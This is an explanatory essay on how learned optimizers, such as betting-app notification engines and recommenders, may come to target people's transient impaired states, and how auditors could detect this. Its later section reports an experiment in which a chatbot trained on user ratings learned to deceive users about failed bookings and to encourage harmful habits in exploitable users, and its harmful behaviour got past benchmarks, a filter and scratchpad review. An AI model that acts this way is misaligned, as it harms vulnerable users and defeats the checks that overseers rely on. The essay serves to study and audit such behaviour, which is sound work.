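# Detecting whether learned optimizers target people's transient states of diminished capacity

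## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Software now picks many of the messages, offers and recommendations that reach people's phones, and much of it learns from data how to choose them. A company names an outcome it wants more of, such as purchases, clicks or minutes of use. The software tries different actions on different people and settles on those that raise the outcome. Such a system is a learned optimizer. (AI safety researchers also use the term for a model that runs its own internal search, which is a separate subject.) People's ability to weigh a choice drops when they are exhausted, upset, drunk or craving something, and they may then be easier to sell to. A learned optimizer could therefore come to act at those times in particular, even though no engineer asked for it and its data has no field labelled "tired". It is hard to find out whether a given system does this,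 mainly because so much of the behaviour looks like ordinary good timing.

### A betting app's message engine

A betting app might use an engine to send promotions to its customers. For each customer, the engine decides at what hour to send the next message and whether to include ten dollars of free bets, a matched deposit, or no bonus. It records a success if the customer deposits money within 24 hours.

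The app is imaginary, but engines of this kind are in commercial use. Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler (2026) describe one in *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing*. Their employer, the marketing company Aampe, runs it for a large delivery app. Before each message, the engine reads the user's demographics, past interactions and history of app use. It then chooses an action, which consists of the wording, the hour and day, and the channel (push notification, email or text). The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action based on the facts about the user. The *reward* is a number computed from what the user does next, such as opening the app or placing an order. Aampe also tries to subtract what the user would have done anyway, so that the reward reflects only the *uplift*, the change that the message caused.

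The engine updates by Thompson sampling. For every action, it keeps a range of plausible values for how well that action works. It draws one value at random from each range, takes the action with the highest draw, and adjusts that action's range when the result comes in. An action with little history has a wide range, so it is sometimes chosen, which keeps the engine experimenting. An action that reliably works well is chosen most of the time. Suppose that, among the betting app's customers who were still active after midnight, 9% deposit when a matched-deposit offer arrives at 1 a.m. and 5% deposit when it arrives at 6 p.m. The range for 1 a.m. settles above the range for 6 p.m., and the engine sends the offer at 1 a.m. more often, without needing any explanation of why that time works better.

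The engine also needs little supervision. Jeunen and colleagues followed 8.8 million lapsed users of an app for 11 months, with the engine handling messages for 90% of them and the other 10% getting the app's usual messages. Marketers curated the engine's material for the first four months, then left it to run alone for seven. Days on which users opened the app from a notification were 65% higher than in the comparison group during the supervised phase and 57% higher afterwards. Purchases barely changed, with days that included a conversion rising 0.3% in the first phase and 0.2% in the second, which is within the margin of error. These results come from a delivery app and were reported by the vendor's own staff, so they are weak evidence of how strongly a bonus affects a gambler. They do show that an engine can run for months on timing that no person chose.

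The choice of reward matters as much as the learning. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) concerns push notifications at the online marketplace Thumbtack, where the outcome the business cares about arrives weeks after the message, too late to learn from. Firms with this problem train on a faster measure. In a simulation built to show the danger, the fast measure correlated well with the real outcome across users (0.77), yet the policy that maximised it settled on the worst message available and did 50% worse than picking at random. If the fast measure is a deposit within 24 hours, a deposit the customer had planned all week counts the same as one she will try to reverse the next morning.

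It is hard to tell how close real betting companies come to the example. In *AI and interactive gambling* (2026), the Australian communications regulator, ACMA, found that licensed operators use AI to tailor promotions to individuals, and quoted an executive at the supplier Bragg Gaming who said its offers came with "a nuanced understanding of player sentiment". ACMA also found some operators reluctant to disclose what they do. Games companies have been more open about timing. Varelas, Bonan and colleagues (2024) describe a system at the mobile games firm King that predicts when a player will next buy something and uses the prediction to present offers.

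### Passing states and lasting traits

An *impaired state* is a passing condition, such as fatigue, distress, craving or intoxication, in which a person is less able to weigh a choice. It differs from lasting characteristics such as age or a gambling disorder, because a customer who is exhausted at 2 a.m. on Sunday may have recovered by Monday lunchtime.

Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023), in *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities*, define a person as vulnerable if "permanent or momentary psychological characteristics" make it particularly hard to choose autonomously and to act with full awareness of the consequences. They separate traits, such as an anxiety disorder, from states, such as a moment of anxiety. They also describe how exploitation can arise without anyone intending it. If a depressed user lingers on bleak posts, a feed tuned for engagement shows more of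 them, by the same process that would send a cooking enthusiast more taco recipes. The user's depression has then become "entangled" with what the system maximises. The paper proposes ways to test a model for such exploitation, but its main example, depression, is a fairly stable condition, and it notes that momentary states have proved harder to recognise from data.

*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) objects to rules that sort chatbot users once, at registration, into vulnerable and not, because someone who is fine in January may not be in March, after a diagnosis or a divorce. It proposes assessing situations instead of people, and distinguishes five: physical, emotional, cognitive, autonomy and relational. Two of these bear most directly on the betting app. In the emotional situation, a person's capacity to regulate emotion is impaired or under strain. In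 the autonomy situation, her decision-making is impaired, under pressure or at risk of being replaced by the system. Xu and colleagues grade every situation along an axis from dispositional (a standing liability) to occurrent (happening now), and an impaired state belongs at the occurrent end. Their categories cover more than impaired states, since the autonomy situation also includes coercion by a partner and the slow habit of letting a chatbot decide. They offer the scheme as a heuristic for designers, and an auditor would still need a way to measure each condition.

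An auditor looking for targeting of a trait compares customers with one another, while an auditor looking for targeting of a state compares the same customer on different nights. Recent reporting on DraftKings, an American betting company, mostly concerns the choice of customers. Tupikova (2026), in *NYT*, relayed a New York Times report about a 2023 model that scored the company's online casino customers on the losses each promotion was expected to produce, and sent more of the bonuses to those with the highest scores. Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges* describes a proposed class action that accuses the company of using AI to find vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose and to entice them with promotions. ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026) reported that Massachusetts is investigating the matter, Maine is monitoring it, and the company denies wrongdoing. Even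 if the ranking worked as described, it would only select customers, and whether any system at the company also selects the nights when their capacity is diminished is a separate question.

In practice the two are hard to tell apart. A customer with a gambling disorder probably has more nights of craving than other customers, so an engine that responded only to craving would still write to her more often. Its yearly total would look like that of an engine that had singled her out. Xu and colleagues' formula is useful to the auditor here: "groups indicate where to look; situations determine what to do". Nyhan, Griffith and colleagues point out in *Vulnerable by Design* that law and policy have mostly focused on groups.

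### Four questions to keep apart

Suppose the auditor finds that the betting app sends its largest bonuses around 2 a.m. to customers who have been losing. People who call this exploitation may mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not settle whether the other three are true.

*Differential treatment* means that the system acts differently when the person is in an impaired state, with legitimate reasons for the difference held fixed. On a night when she has been awake for twenty hours, the customer gets a matched-deposit offer. On a rested night, with the same balance, the same matches on and the same entitlement to bonuses, she gets nothing. If S stands for the state (1 for impaired, 0 for not), L for the legitimate reasons and A for the action, the claim is that

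P(A | S = 1, L) ≠ P(A | S = 0, L)

for at least some values of L. Most of the argument will be over what belongs in L. Hour of day looks like a legitimate reason. It is also a *proxy* for fatigue, a recorded quantity that carries information about an unrecorded one. An auditor who holds the hour fixed may clear an engine that responds to tiredness entirely by way of the clock.

*Reliance on impairment* is a claim about why the treatment differs. Suppose a bonus raises the customer's chance of depositing from 4% to 12% when she is exhausted, and from 4% to 6% when she is rested. The uplift is eight points when she is exhausted and only two when she is rested, so an engine with a limited budget of bonuses will offer them on nights when she is exhausted. Now imagine that exhaustion made no difference to how she responds, and that the engine were retrained. If the 2 a.m. offers disappear, the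 original engine was relying on her impairment. If they continue because 2 a.m. is when she is on her phone, the difference had another source. This question is much harder to answer than the one about treatment because nobody can directly observe what the engine would do if exhaustion had no effect on her response.

*Later regret* concerns the customer's own judgement after she has recovered. She deposits $200 at 2.10 a.m., and at eight she writes to customer support to ask for it back and sets herself a deposit limit. Her regret is evidence about the choice and only indirectly about the engine, because people also regret deposits that no message prompted, and a customer who wins may regret nothing. Her tapping "accept" does not settle the question in the operator's favour either. Xu and colleagues argue that surface consent is no evidence of autonomy, because a person under pressure may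 state her decision firmly.

*Inducement* means that the system brings about the impaired state or prolongs it. The engine sends a small free bet at 11 p.m., another at 11.40 and a third at 12.30. The customer stays up to use them, and the large deposit offer arrives at 2 a.m., when she is worn out. Xu and colleagues call vulnerability "pathogenic" when a response meant to help creates or worsens it, and Nyhan and colleagues argue more broadly that a recommender's design can make any user vulnerable, whatever her characteristics. Inducement does not need a learned optimizer. Scientific American's *How ‘Dark Patterns’ in Sports Betting Apps Keep Users Gambling* describes a prompt to place another bet immediately after the last one, which a designer could write into the app. The auditor of a message engine has to ask whether the engine learned its sequence of messages because that sequence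 makes money.

### Innocent explanations for the same pattern

A cluster of 2 a.m. bonuses in the logs is weak evidence for any of this, because several ordinary processes leave the same trace.

People have free time at night. A customer who works until ten may open the app only after midnight, so a message sent at noon would go unread. Learning such habits is the stated purpose of these engines. Aampe's, for example, sets its send times relative to each user's usual pattern of engagement. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) gives the commercial reason: a dinner notification at 6 a.m. is wasted. Free time is also a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the person's state and what the system does. On a Saturday night the customer is more likely to be drinking and more likely to be looking at her phone, so an engine that responds only to her phone use will appear to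 respond to her drinking.

For *Pushing Addiction* (2025), staff of the National Consumers League (NCL), an American consumer group, opened accounts with the three biggest sports betting platforms and collected more than 100 push notifications in four weeks. NCL's *Inside the Predatory Playbook of Sports Betting Apps* reports that 62% of the notifications pushed users to place immediate bets during sporting events. This is aggressive marketing, but the match schedule alone could explain the timing.

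Customers may also ask for bonuses more often at night. If they open the bonus page or message support about free bets mostly after midnight, an engine that responds to requests will give most of its bonuses then.

The operator may also have set the schedule by hand, with no learning involved. Jeunen and colleagues describe this as the traditional practice, with marketers setting static rules based on intuition or a few tests. Such a rule can look personal to an outsider. Pearson and Alcantara (2026), in *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP*, recount that Pearson lost $1,800 on basketball in one night and the next day received an email with the subject line "Welcome to the DraftKings VIP Showcase". A learned model might have detected that he was chasing his losses, but a simple rule that invites anyone who stakes more than a set sum in a week would have produced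 the same email. A fixed schedule rules out targeting by a learned optimizer but not by the operator, since a marketing manager can also target tired people.

Some of the 2 a.m. offers may just be experiments. An engine that uses Thompson sampling keeps trying actions for which it has little data, so in its first weeks it will send many messages at odd hours for that reason alone.

### Timing that helps

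Acting on a person's state can also be the right thing to do. ACMA describes systems that detect rising stakes or lengthening sessions and respond by suggesting a break, temporarily blocking high-stakes games or referring the player to professional support. Strümke and colleagues mention the suicide-prevention tools Facebook has offered for more than a decade, although they doubt that users' participation is really voluntary. Xu and colleagues cite documented cases in which companion chatbots eased suicidal thoughts among students who had no one else to talk to, and they consider losing such help a drawback of any rule that makes a system respond to everyone alike.

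A *state-blind policy*, one that its designers have trained or restricted so that it cannot respond to the person's momentary condition, would have the same drawback. In the betting app, it would stop the engine from singling out exhausted customers for deposit offers, but it would also stop the engine from responding to a customer's bad night by offering a way to pause the account. Differential treatment therefore cannot be the whole complaint. Relying on people's impairment cannot be the whole complaint either. If the operator rewarded the engine for every customer who agreed to take a break, and exhausted customers agreed more readily, the engine would learn to write to them at 2 a.m. because they were exhausted, and most of them might be glad of it on Monday.

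## Why an optimizer can learn to use impaired states without being told to

The betting app's engine tends to send messages when they make the most difference. If messages make more difference to exhausted people, the engine will drift towards sending them at times when exhaustion is common. A few lines of arithmetic show how this happens and why the resulting pattern of messages is poor evidence of what caused it.

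### Uplift under a limited budget

Suppose a message raises the chance of a deposit by u1 percentage points when the customer is in an impaired state and by u0 points when she is not. The engine cannot observe her state. It observes features of the occasion, such as the hour; call these x. On some fraction of the occasions with features x, p(x), she is impaired. The average uplift of a message sent on such an occasion is

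p(x)u1 + (1 − p(x))u0

which equals u0 + p(x)(u1 − u0). Whenever u1 is larger than u0, the average rises with p(x), so the occasions with the highest uplift are those on which impairment is most likely.

Suppose a message yields u1 = 6 points if the customer is impaired and u0 = 2 if not. Half of the customers active at night are impaired, compared with one in ten of those active by day. A night message then yields an average of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.0 points, and a day message yields 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4. An engine that can send only one message therefore sends it at night.

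The engine can find the 4.0 and the 2.4 through ordinary trial and error. It never calculates p(x), u1 or u0, and nobody has to label anyone as impaired.

If messages cost nothing, the engine would send both, since both uplifts are positive. It has to choose because its budget is limited. Lin, Yang and Mo (2026), in *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting*, give a rule for allocating a limited budget across promotions of the kind their employer, LinkedIn, might offer. In their illustration, a platform can afford to give a $100 credit on only 20% of occasions. The credit raises the outcome by 3 points among heavy users, who do well on that outcome anyway, and by 15 points among persuadable moderate users, so the moderate users should get it. The best policy takes the action with the highest uplift minus λ times cost, where λ is a weight that rises when spending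 runs ahead of the budget. If the betting app can afford only as many bonuses as it has night-time occasions, λ times the cost of a bonus settles between 2.4 and 4.0 points, and daytime customers get nothing.

Notifications are also scarce because people who get too many switch them off. The video app Kuaishou gives each user a daily quota. *TIM* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Kuaishou's system divides the day into slots, predicts the click rate in each slot from the user's past clicks and viewing, and spreads the quota in proportion to those predictions. Compared with even spacing, this raised the click rate by 1.2% and the number of daily users by 0.1%. At Douyin, which has over a billion users, the system described in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) decides whether to send a notification now and when to decide again.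 Its reward counts a return to the app and subtracts a penalty if the user turns notifications off. Its inputs include features of the user, the current time and the time of the last notification. The arithmetic above requires only ordinary inputs like these. However, the gains at both companies are averages over all users, so they do not show that the gains came from tired people.

Better proxies make the effect stronger. Suppose the betting app also records typing errors, and that a customer who is mistyping at 1 a.m. is impaired nine times in ten, while one who types cleanly at that hour is impaired one time in twenty. The uplift is now 5.6 points for customers who mistype and 2.2 points for those who type cleanly, so the engine can skip the alert customers it used to write to at night.

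The argument depends on u1 being larger than u0, which may not be true. An exhausted person may have put her phone away, and someone in distress may have no interest in a bonus. In those cases the engine learns not to target impaired people. Which of the two is larger may also differ between actions in the same app. For example, fatigue could make a customer more likely to accept a one-tap bonus but less likely to finish a form that asks for identity documents.

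### Leisure gives the same numbers

Now suppose that impairment does not affect how customers respond, but free time does. A message raises the chance of a deposit by 6 points when the customer is free and by 2 points when she is busy. She is free half the time at night and a tenth of the time by day. The average uplift is again 4.0 points at night and 2.4 by day, so the engine again sends its messages at night.

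An auditor who has only the hours, the messages and the deposits cannot tell these two cases apart. A longer log would not help, because both cases would produce the same frequencies. The leisure explanation is also plausible. Ji and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a good time to send a notification is when a person pauses work and has time to spare.

The derivation implicitly assumed that the hour affects uplift only through impairment. Without that assumption, u1 and u0 can also vary with x, and the night-time average becomes p(x)u1(x) + (1 − p(x))u0(x). An average of 4.0 could mean 6 points for impaired customers and 2 for the rest, or 4 points for everybody. The auditor therefore needs to know whether u1 exceeds u0 at the same hour and with the same amount of free time. That takes either an independent measure of the customer's state or a way to change how much that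 state affects the engine's reward, for example by retraining it on a reward that impairment does not raise. Fatigue and leisure may also both contribute, in which case it is useful to ask how much of the extra uplift would remain if everyone were rested.

### Waiting for a state and causing one

So far the engine has responded to the customer's state without changing it. An engine whose messages can keep her awake can also profit by causing her impairment. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides terms for distinguishing these two strategies. It represents such situations as causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node is the system's decision, another is its reward, and the rest are facts about the world. An arrow from a fact to the decision means that the system can observe that fact before acting.

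A policy *responds* to a variable if forcing the variable to a different value would change the action in some circumstances. The variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. This is possible if the diagram still has a chain of arrows from the variable to the decision after the arrows from observations that carry no useful information are deleted. In the paper's main example, a university predicts applicants' grades. Race influences which high school an applicant attended, and the high school helps to predict grades, so the predictor has an incentive to respond to race even though race is not an input. The incentive disappears if the university removes the high school from the inputs.

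Fatigue and typing speed fit the same pattern. Fatigue slows typing, which the engine observes, and raises the chance of a deposit, so an optimal engine may respond to fatigue. The hour of day is different because it influences fatigue but is not influenced by it. An engine that observes only the hour will still send the offer at 1 a.m. if the customer napped after work and is fresh, so it has no response incentive on fatigue in the technical sense.

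Deleting typing speed from the inputs would remove the response incentive but leave the 1 a.m. offers in place, and those offers would still earn more because many of the people who receive them are tired. Another of the paper's concepts, *value of information*, covers this case. A variable has value of information if the system could earn more by observing it before acting. Fatigue has it for the clock-only engine, since an engine that knew each customer's state could send every message on a 6-point occasion, while the clock gives it only 4. Everitt and colleagues note that a system can gain access to a sensitive attribute through unanticipated correlations with its inputs, and that checking for value of information may reveal the problem early. For the betting app, this check would give the auditor a reason to look again at any new input correlated with fatigue.

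Causing a state corresponds to an *instrumental control incentive*. The informal test is whether the reward could change if the system chose its action's effect on the variable separately from the action's other effects. In the diagram, a chain of arrows has to run from the decision through the variable to the reward. The betting app's late-night free bets fit this pattern because they raise deposits by exhausting users. In a similar example from Everitt and colleagues, a recommender might raise its click rate by showing posts that stir strong feelings, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. Researchers have trained recommenders on simulated users to see whether the recommenders learn such tactics, which some call user tampering.

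How long the engine waits before scoring a message can affect whether it learns to use impaired states. The betting app counts any deposit within 24 hours, so a free bet sent at 11 p.m. gets credit for a large deposit at 2 a.m., even if the engine chooses each message separately without planning ahead. With a ten-minute window, the free bet would get no credit for that deposit.

Everitt and colleagues also suggest a remedy. The designers train a separate model to predict what the user would have clicked on before the system influenced her, and they reward the recommender for those predicted clicks, so it gains no reward by changing her opinions. The betting app could likewise reward its engine for the deposits that a model predicts from the customer's condition at the start of the evening. Keeping her awake would then no longer increase the engine's reward. Writing to her on evenings when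 she was already exhausted still would, because the predicted deposits would be higher on those evenings. The remedy therefore removes the incentive to cause exhaustion but not the incentive to wait for it.

A platform might also want to induce an impaired state because it makes people more predictable. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) shows formally that a company selling predictions can reduce its errors by pushing people towards what it predicted. In the paper's starkest example, a stress-reduction app buys forecasts of which users are at risk of poor mental health, and the platform makes its forecasts accurate by raising the actual risk for users it predicted were at high risk. The paper says platforms have the means and the motive to do this, but offers no new evidence that any platform does.

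The diagrams have similar limits, since they describe optimal policies and a trained engine may fall well short of optimal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would gain from controlling a variable, from intention, which concerns a system's reasons for choosing its policy. Finding the incentive in the betting app's diagram therefore does not show that the engine acts on it. Everitt and colleagues add that their method requires the causal relations to be known and cannot compare the strength of different incentives. An auditor can use the method to decide what to test, but needs data to measure the size of any effect.

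### A user with two selves

The optimizer counts every deposit or click as a success. Companies often assume that people choose what they want, so more use means happier users. Economists call this assumption revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model what happens when it is false. In their model, the platform wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

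In their model, a user scrolls through items one at a time and has two selves. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item just consumed. "System 2" looks ahead, and the model counts its preferences as the user's real ones. After each item, there is a chance m that system 1 wants another, in which case she carries on without considering whether to stop. The paper calls this quality of the content its moreishness. If system 1 is not interested, system 2 decides. Items are worth v each to system 2 until it has had enough, which happens after any given item with probability 1 − q. Every item also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. This gives

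expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

In both lines the first term covers the part of the session that system 2 wanted. The second covers the part after it had had enough, when system 1 keeps her scrolling. If the net value would be negative, system 2 keeps her off the platform altogether. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the formulas give:

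| Moreishness (m) | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

As the platform tries more moreish content, engagement rises from each row of the table to the next, while the user gets less value. She quits once moreishness goes just past 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net value of zero. They suggest that this is why some of a platform's heaviest users abruptly delete their accounts.

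Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. Suppose the platform leaves m at zero and finds content that holds system 2's interest for longer, raising q from one half to two thirds. The user again views three items on average, but her net value is 6, compared with 3 in the table's three-item row. Session length is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart, much as the betting app's log couldn't be used to tell fatigue from leisure. According to the paper, engagement is a reasonable guide to value when no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same per item.

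The platform can detect the gap in several ways. It can survey people after their sessions, and if satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. It can ask people how long they meant to stay and compare that with how long they stayed; in the model, the average difference is m/(1 − m). It can check whether sessions are getting longer while fewer people visit. It can also suggest a break, which gives system 2 a chance to take over, and count how many people leave at that point. Autoplay does the opposite, so if turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

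The paper's model treats moreishness, m, as a fixed property of the app's content and design, however tired the user is. A natural extension would let m rise with fatigue. If the same feed has an m of 0.5 when the user is rested and 0.75 when she is exhausted, she views three items on a rested evening, for a net value of 3, and five on an exhausted one, for a net value of 1. An optimizer rewarded for items viewed would then gain more by drawing her in when she is exhausted. She has some protection, because system 2 decides whether to open the app and can leave it closed if she knows how such evenings go. A notification that she taps on impulse would bypass that decision. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about videos embedded in other sites, which reach the user before system 2 can refuse.

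### Enrichment and temptation

Session length is not much use for studying a single choice, such as whether to accept a bonus. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model which item a person picks. Each item has some *enrichment* for her, meaning the value she really gets from it, and some *temptation*, meaning its immediate pull. She picks the item with the highest score on

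w × enrichment + (1 − w) × temptation

where w is the weight she puts on enrichment when choosing. When she rates an item afterwards, she uses the same formula with a larger w, because rating involves more reflection. Her choices also include an outside option, something she could do off the platform.

Suppose a documentary has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, and a clip show has 3 and 9. When she chooses with a w of 0.25, she scores the documentary at 3.5 and the clip show at 7.5, so she watches the clip show. When she rates them with a w of 0.75, she gives the documentary 6.5 and the clip show 4.5. The conflict is visible only when her choices and ratings are compared. Anwar and colleagues estimate enrichment and temptation from three sources: what people chose from the items on offer, how they rated what they consumed, and brief surveys about how worthwhile their time off the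 platform is.

In this model, a recommendation can do harm if a tempting item displaces a better one. But recommending only the most enriching items can fail too. If a user's outside option is online gambling, an enriching lecture will not hold her attention, and she may be better off with an entertaining science programme. If her outside option is revising for an exam, the best recommendation may be something dull enough that she goes back to revising. The paper derives the best policy for a platform that knows everything except which outside option is available at the moment. Under that policy, the platform recommends whatever gives the highest expected enrichment once the outside option is taken into account.

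The evidence for the model comes from simulations. With 1,000 artificial users and 250 items, the proposed policy beat recommenders based on clicks, ratings, enrichment alone and temptation alone. When the platform's items were better for people than the alternatives, recommending by clicks did more good than recommending by ratings because it kept users away from something worse. Another test used real film ratings from the MovieLens website. The data does not record which films the site recommended, so Anwar and colleagues reconstructed the recommendations and choices from the times of the ratings, and assumed that temptation had no influence on the ratings. The test shows that the method runs on realistic data, but it gives little evidence of how strongly temptation affects real viewers.

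As with moreishness, w is fixed for each person, but an impaired state would be a temporary fall in w. If the viewer's w is 0.6 on a rested evening, she scores the documentary at 5.6 and the clip show at 5.4, so she watches the documentary. On an exhausted evening, with w back at 0.25, she watches the clip show. To detect this, an auditor would need the same person's choices in both conditions and ratings she gave after recovering. A rating she enters at 2 a.m., straight after watching, may be as impulsive as the choice itself.

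### Obsession and enjoyment

In the interview *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms* (Rand and Hendrix, 2025), Cornell doctoral candidate Cristiana Firullo describes opening Instagram for entertainment while she had an eating disorder and finding almost nothing but exercise and food. She blames unsophisticated algorithms that use engagement as a stand-in for happiness and cannot detect when it comes from obsession. She does not think platforms intend this, since happy users come back and bring in money. Obsessive users give a stronger signal than contented ones, so they get more of the same material, which feeds the obsession. Moderators cannot fix this by removing posts, because each smoothie recipe is harmless and the harm comes from seeing them all together. She mentions online gambling as another setting in which people are vulnerable in this way.

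An experiment on TikTok gives Firullo some support. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, by Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, ran 30 new accounts for a week with automated users. Some first searched for expressions of distress and others for help. They then engaged with mental health videos, avoided them or watched passively. The feed responded far more to how the accounts watched than to what they had searched for, as Firullo would expect. Among those that engaged, about 45% of each day's recommendations soon concerned mental health. Because the users were automated, the experiment cannot show how the feed affects someone in distress.

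Firullo's account is compatible with the derivation at the start of this section, in which the engine does harm because it picks out impaired people so well. The engine separates high-uplift occasions from low-uplift ones, and it can do that accurately without distinguishing obsession from enjoyment, since both raise the reward.

The two explanations have different implications for what a company should do. If the only problem were crude algorithms, better detection of vulnerable users would help. If the reward stays the same, however, better detection could easily make things worse. The betting app's engine gains 4 points per message when it has only the clock to go by, and 6 when it can recognise exhaustion. Firullo asks platforms to adopt measures of well-being other than engagement, but this would help only if it changed the reward. Platforms may also be better able to recognise vulnerability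 than she believes. Strümke and colleagues cite a leaked Facebook document, reported in the press in 2017, about models that identified users as young as 14 who were feeling vulnerable.

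## Experiments that train optimizers on simulated and real people

Singling out impaired people can raise an optimizer's reward, but ordinary training might not find that strategy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a similar case by training a chatbot on ratings from simulated users, a few of whom rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to give harmful advice to those few and to treat everyone else well. However, those few differed from the other users in their lasting character, so it remains open whether a system would also learn to target people in a passing state.

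### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and trained it further in rounds. In each round, the chatbot replied to a new batch of users, and a second language model played each user and scored the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then applied Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes a model more likely to write replies like the good examples and less likely to write replies like the bad ones. KTO suits this feedback because it does not need two answers to the same question. The next round started from the updated model, and training continued until the scores stopped rising.

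At first, all the simulated users gave feedback that the chatbot could exploit. In the therapy setting, they wanted support for a harmful habit such as gambling or smoking, and the chatbot learned to encourage it. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her on how to avoid being noticed. In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the advice setting, users asked whether to try something risky for the first time, and the chatbot left out the drawbacks. When users asked political questions, it strongly agreed with their views, however extreme. All this behavior appeared within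 a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in almost all cases outside the advice setting.

Some of this behaviour follows from how the researchers wrote the simulation. Unlike in the simulation, real booking tools sometimes work, and real people who take up smoking do not reliably enjoy it and thank the chatbot. Williams and colleagues concede this and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. Their next experiment is more convincing because it relies on far fewer assumptions about users.

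### Two users in a hundred

For the therapy setting, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write profiles for two groups of users, one gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and the other independent. The chatbot could read these profiles, which were presented as notes from earlier conversations. Only the gullible users gave the chatbot high ratings when it encouraged a harmful habit. Even when they made up 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

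The chatbot might have relied on the word "gullible" to identify exploitable users, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues and made half of the users exploitable. In one version, the profiles differed only in favourite colour. Exploitable users had a lucky red armband or a red stethoscope cover, while the others kept a blue stress ball or painted blue seascapes. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had with the gullible users. The researchers suspect that reading "gullible" had made it more careful at first. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It gave harmful replies in 75% of its conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

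The colour result matters most for an auditor. Red has no meaning in itself, and the chatbot responded to it only because red predicted ratings. A chatbot could respond to the time of day or a run of typing errors in the same way if exhausted people rated replies differently.

Williams and colleagues got harmful behaviour from Llama-3-8B, released in 2024, and from three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are far behind current ones. Newer models often get extra reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to improve their step-by-step reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian and McCarthy (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found that such training increases specification gaming, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its task is specified. Their test settings include customer service and sales.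 So there is little reason to think progress since 2024 has removed the problem. But their finding does not show that newer models pick out vulnerable users, because a model can exploit a badly specified task without exploiting a person.

### Safeguards that missed the problem

A company that ran standard tests on these chatbots might not have noticed anything wrong. Williams and colleagues used two benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one for toxic language. Even chatbots trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as the original model, and when 2% of users were exploitable, there was no difference. The benchmark questions probably contain none of the cues that trigger the harmful replies, so the chatbot answers them as it would answer an ordinary user.

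The researchers mixed examples of safe behaviour into every round of training, and in some runs these made up as much as three quarters of the data. The therapy chatbot's benchmark scores improved, but this was false reassurance because the chatbot stayed nearly as harmful.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before each round of training. This often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to spot. The filter let this through even though its instructions included the fact that users could not see the failed bookings. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot kept producing them after training only on borderline ones that the filter had passed.

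Reading the chatbot's reasoning was not much better. When the researchers gave it a private scratchpad, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues also point out that written reasoning may differ from the process that produced the reply. An auditor therefore could not take an innocent explanation as proof that nothing was wrong.

### Replacing traits with states

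This was not an experiment on passing states, as one of the scratchpad examples shows. A simulated restaurant owner named Pedro has been off methamphetamine for three days. He writes that he is exhausted, can barely keep his eyes open at work and is tempted to take a small dose. If his profile describes him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the chatbot tells him to take it. If the profile describes him as willing to examine what his addiction has done to his family, the chatbot urges him not to. Pedro is equally exhausted in both versions, so his exhaustion cannot explain the difference. The example also doesn't show that the chatbot would ignore exhaustion in general, because the researchers never made ratings depend on it.

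An experiment on states would keep Pedro's character fixed and change his condition between conversations. Each simulated person might have twenty conversations, with a coin toss before each one to decide whether he is rested or exhausted. The model that plays him would be given the result, and would rate a reply that endorses a relapse highly when he is exhausted and poorly when he is rested. The chatbot would receive only traces of his condition, such as clumsy typing or a message sent at 3 a.m. Everyone would be exhausted about half the time, so identifying gullible people would not improve the chatbot's ratings. After training, the researchers would send it pairs of messages from new people, with the same request and profile but with traces of exhaustion in only one. The chatbot would show differential treatment if it endorsed the relapse more often when those traces were present.

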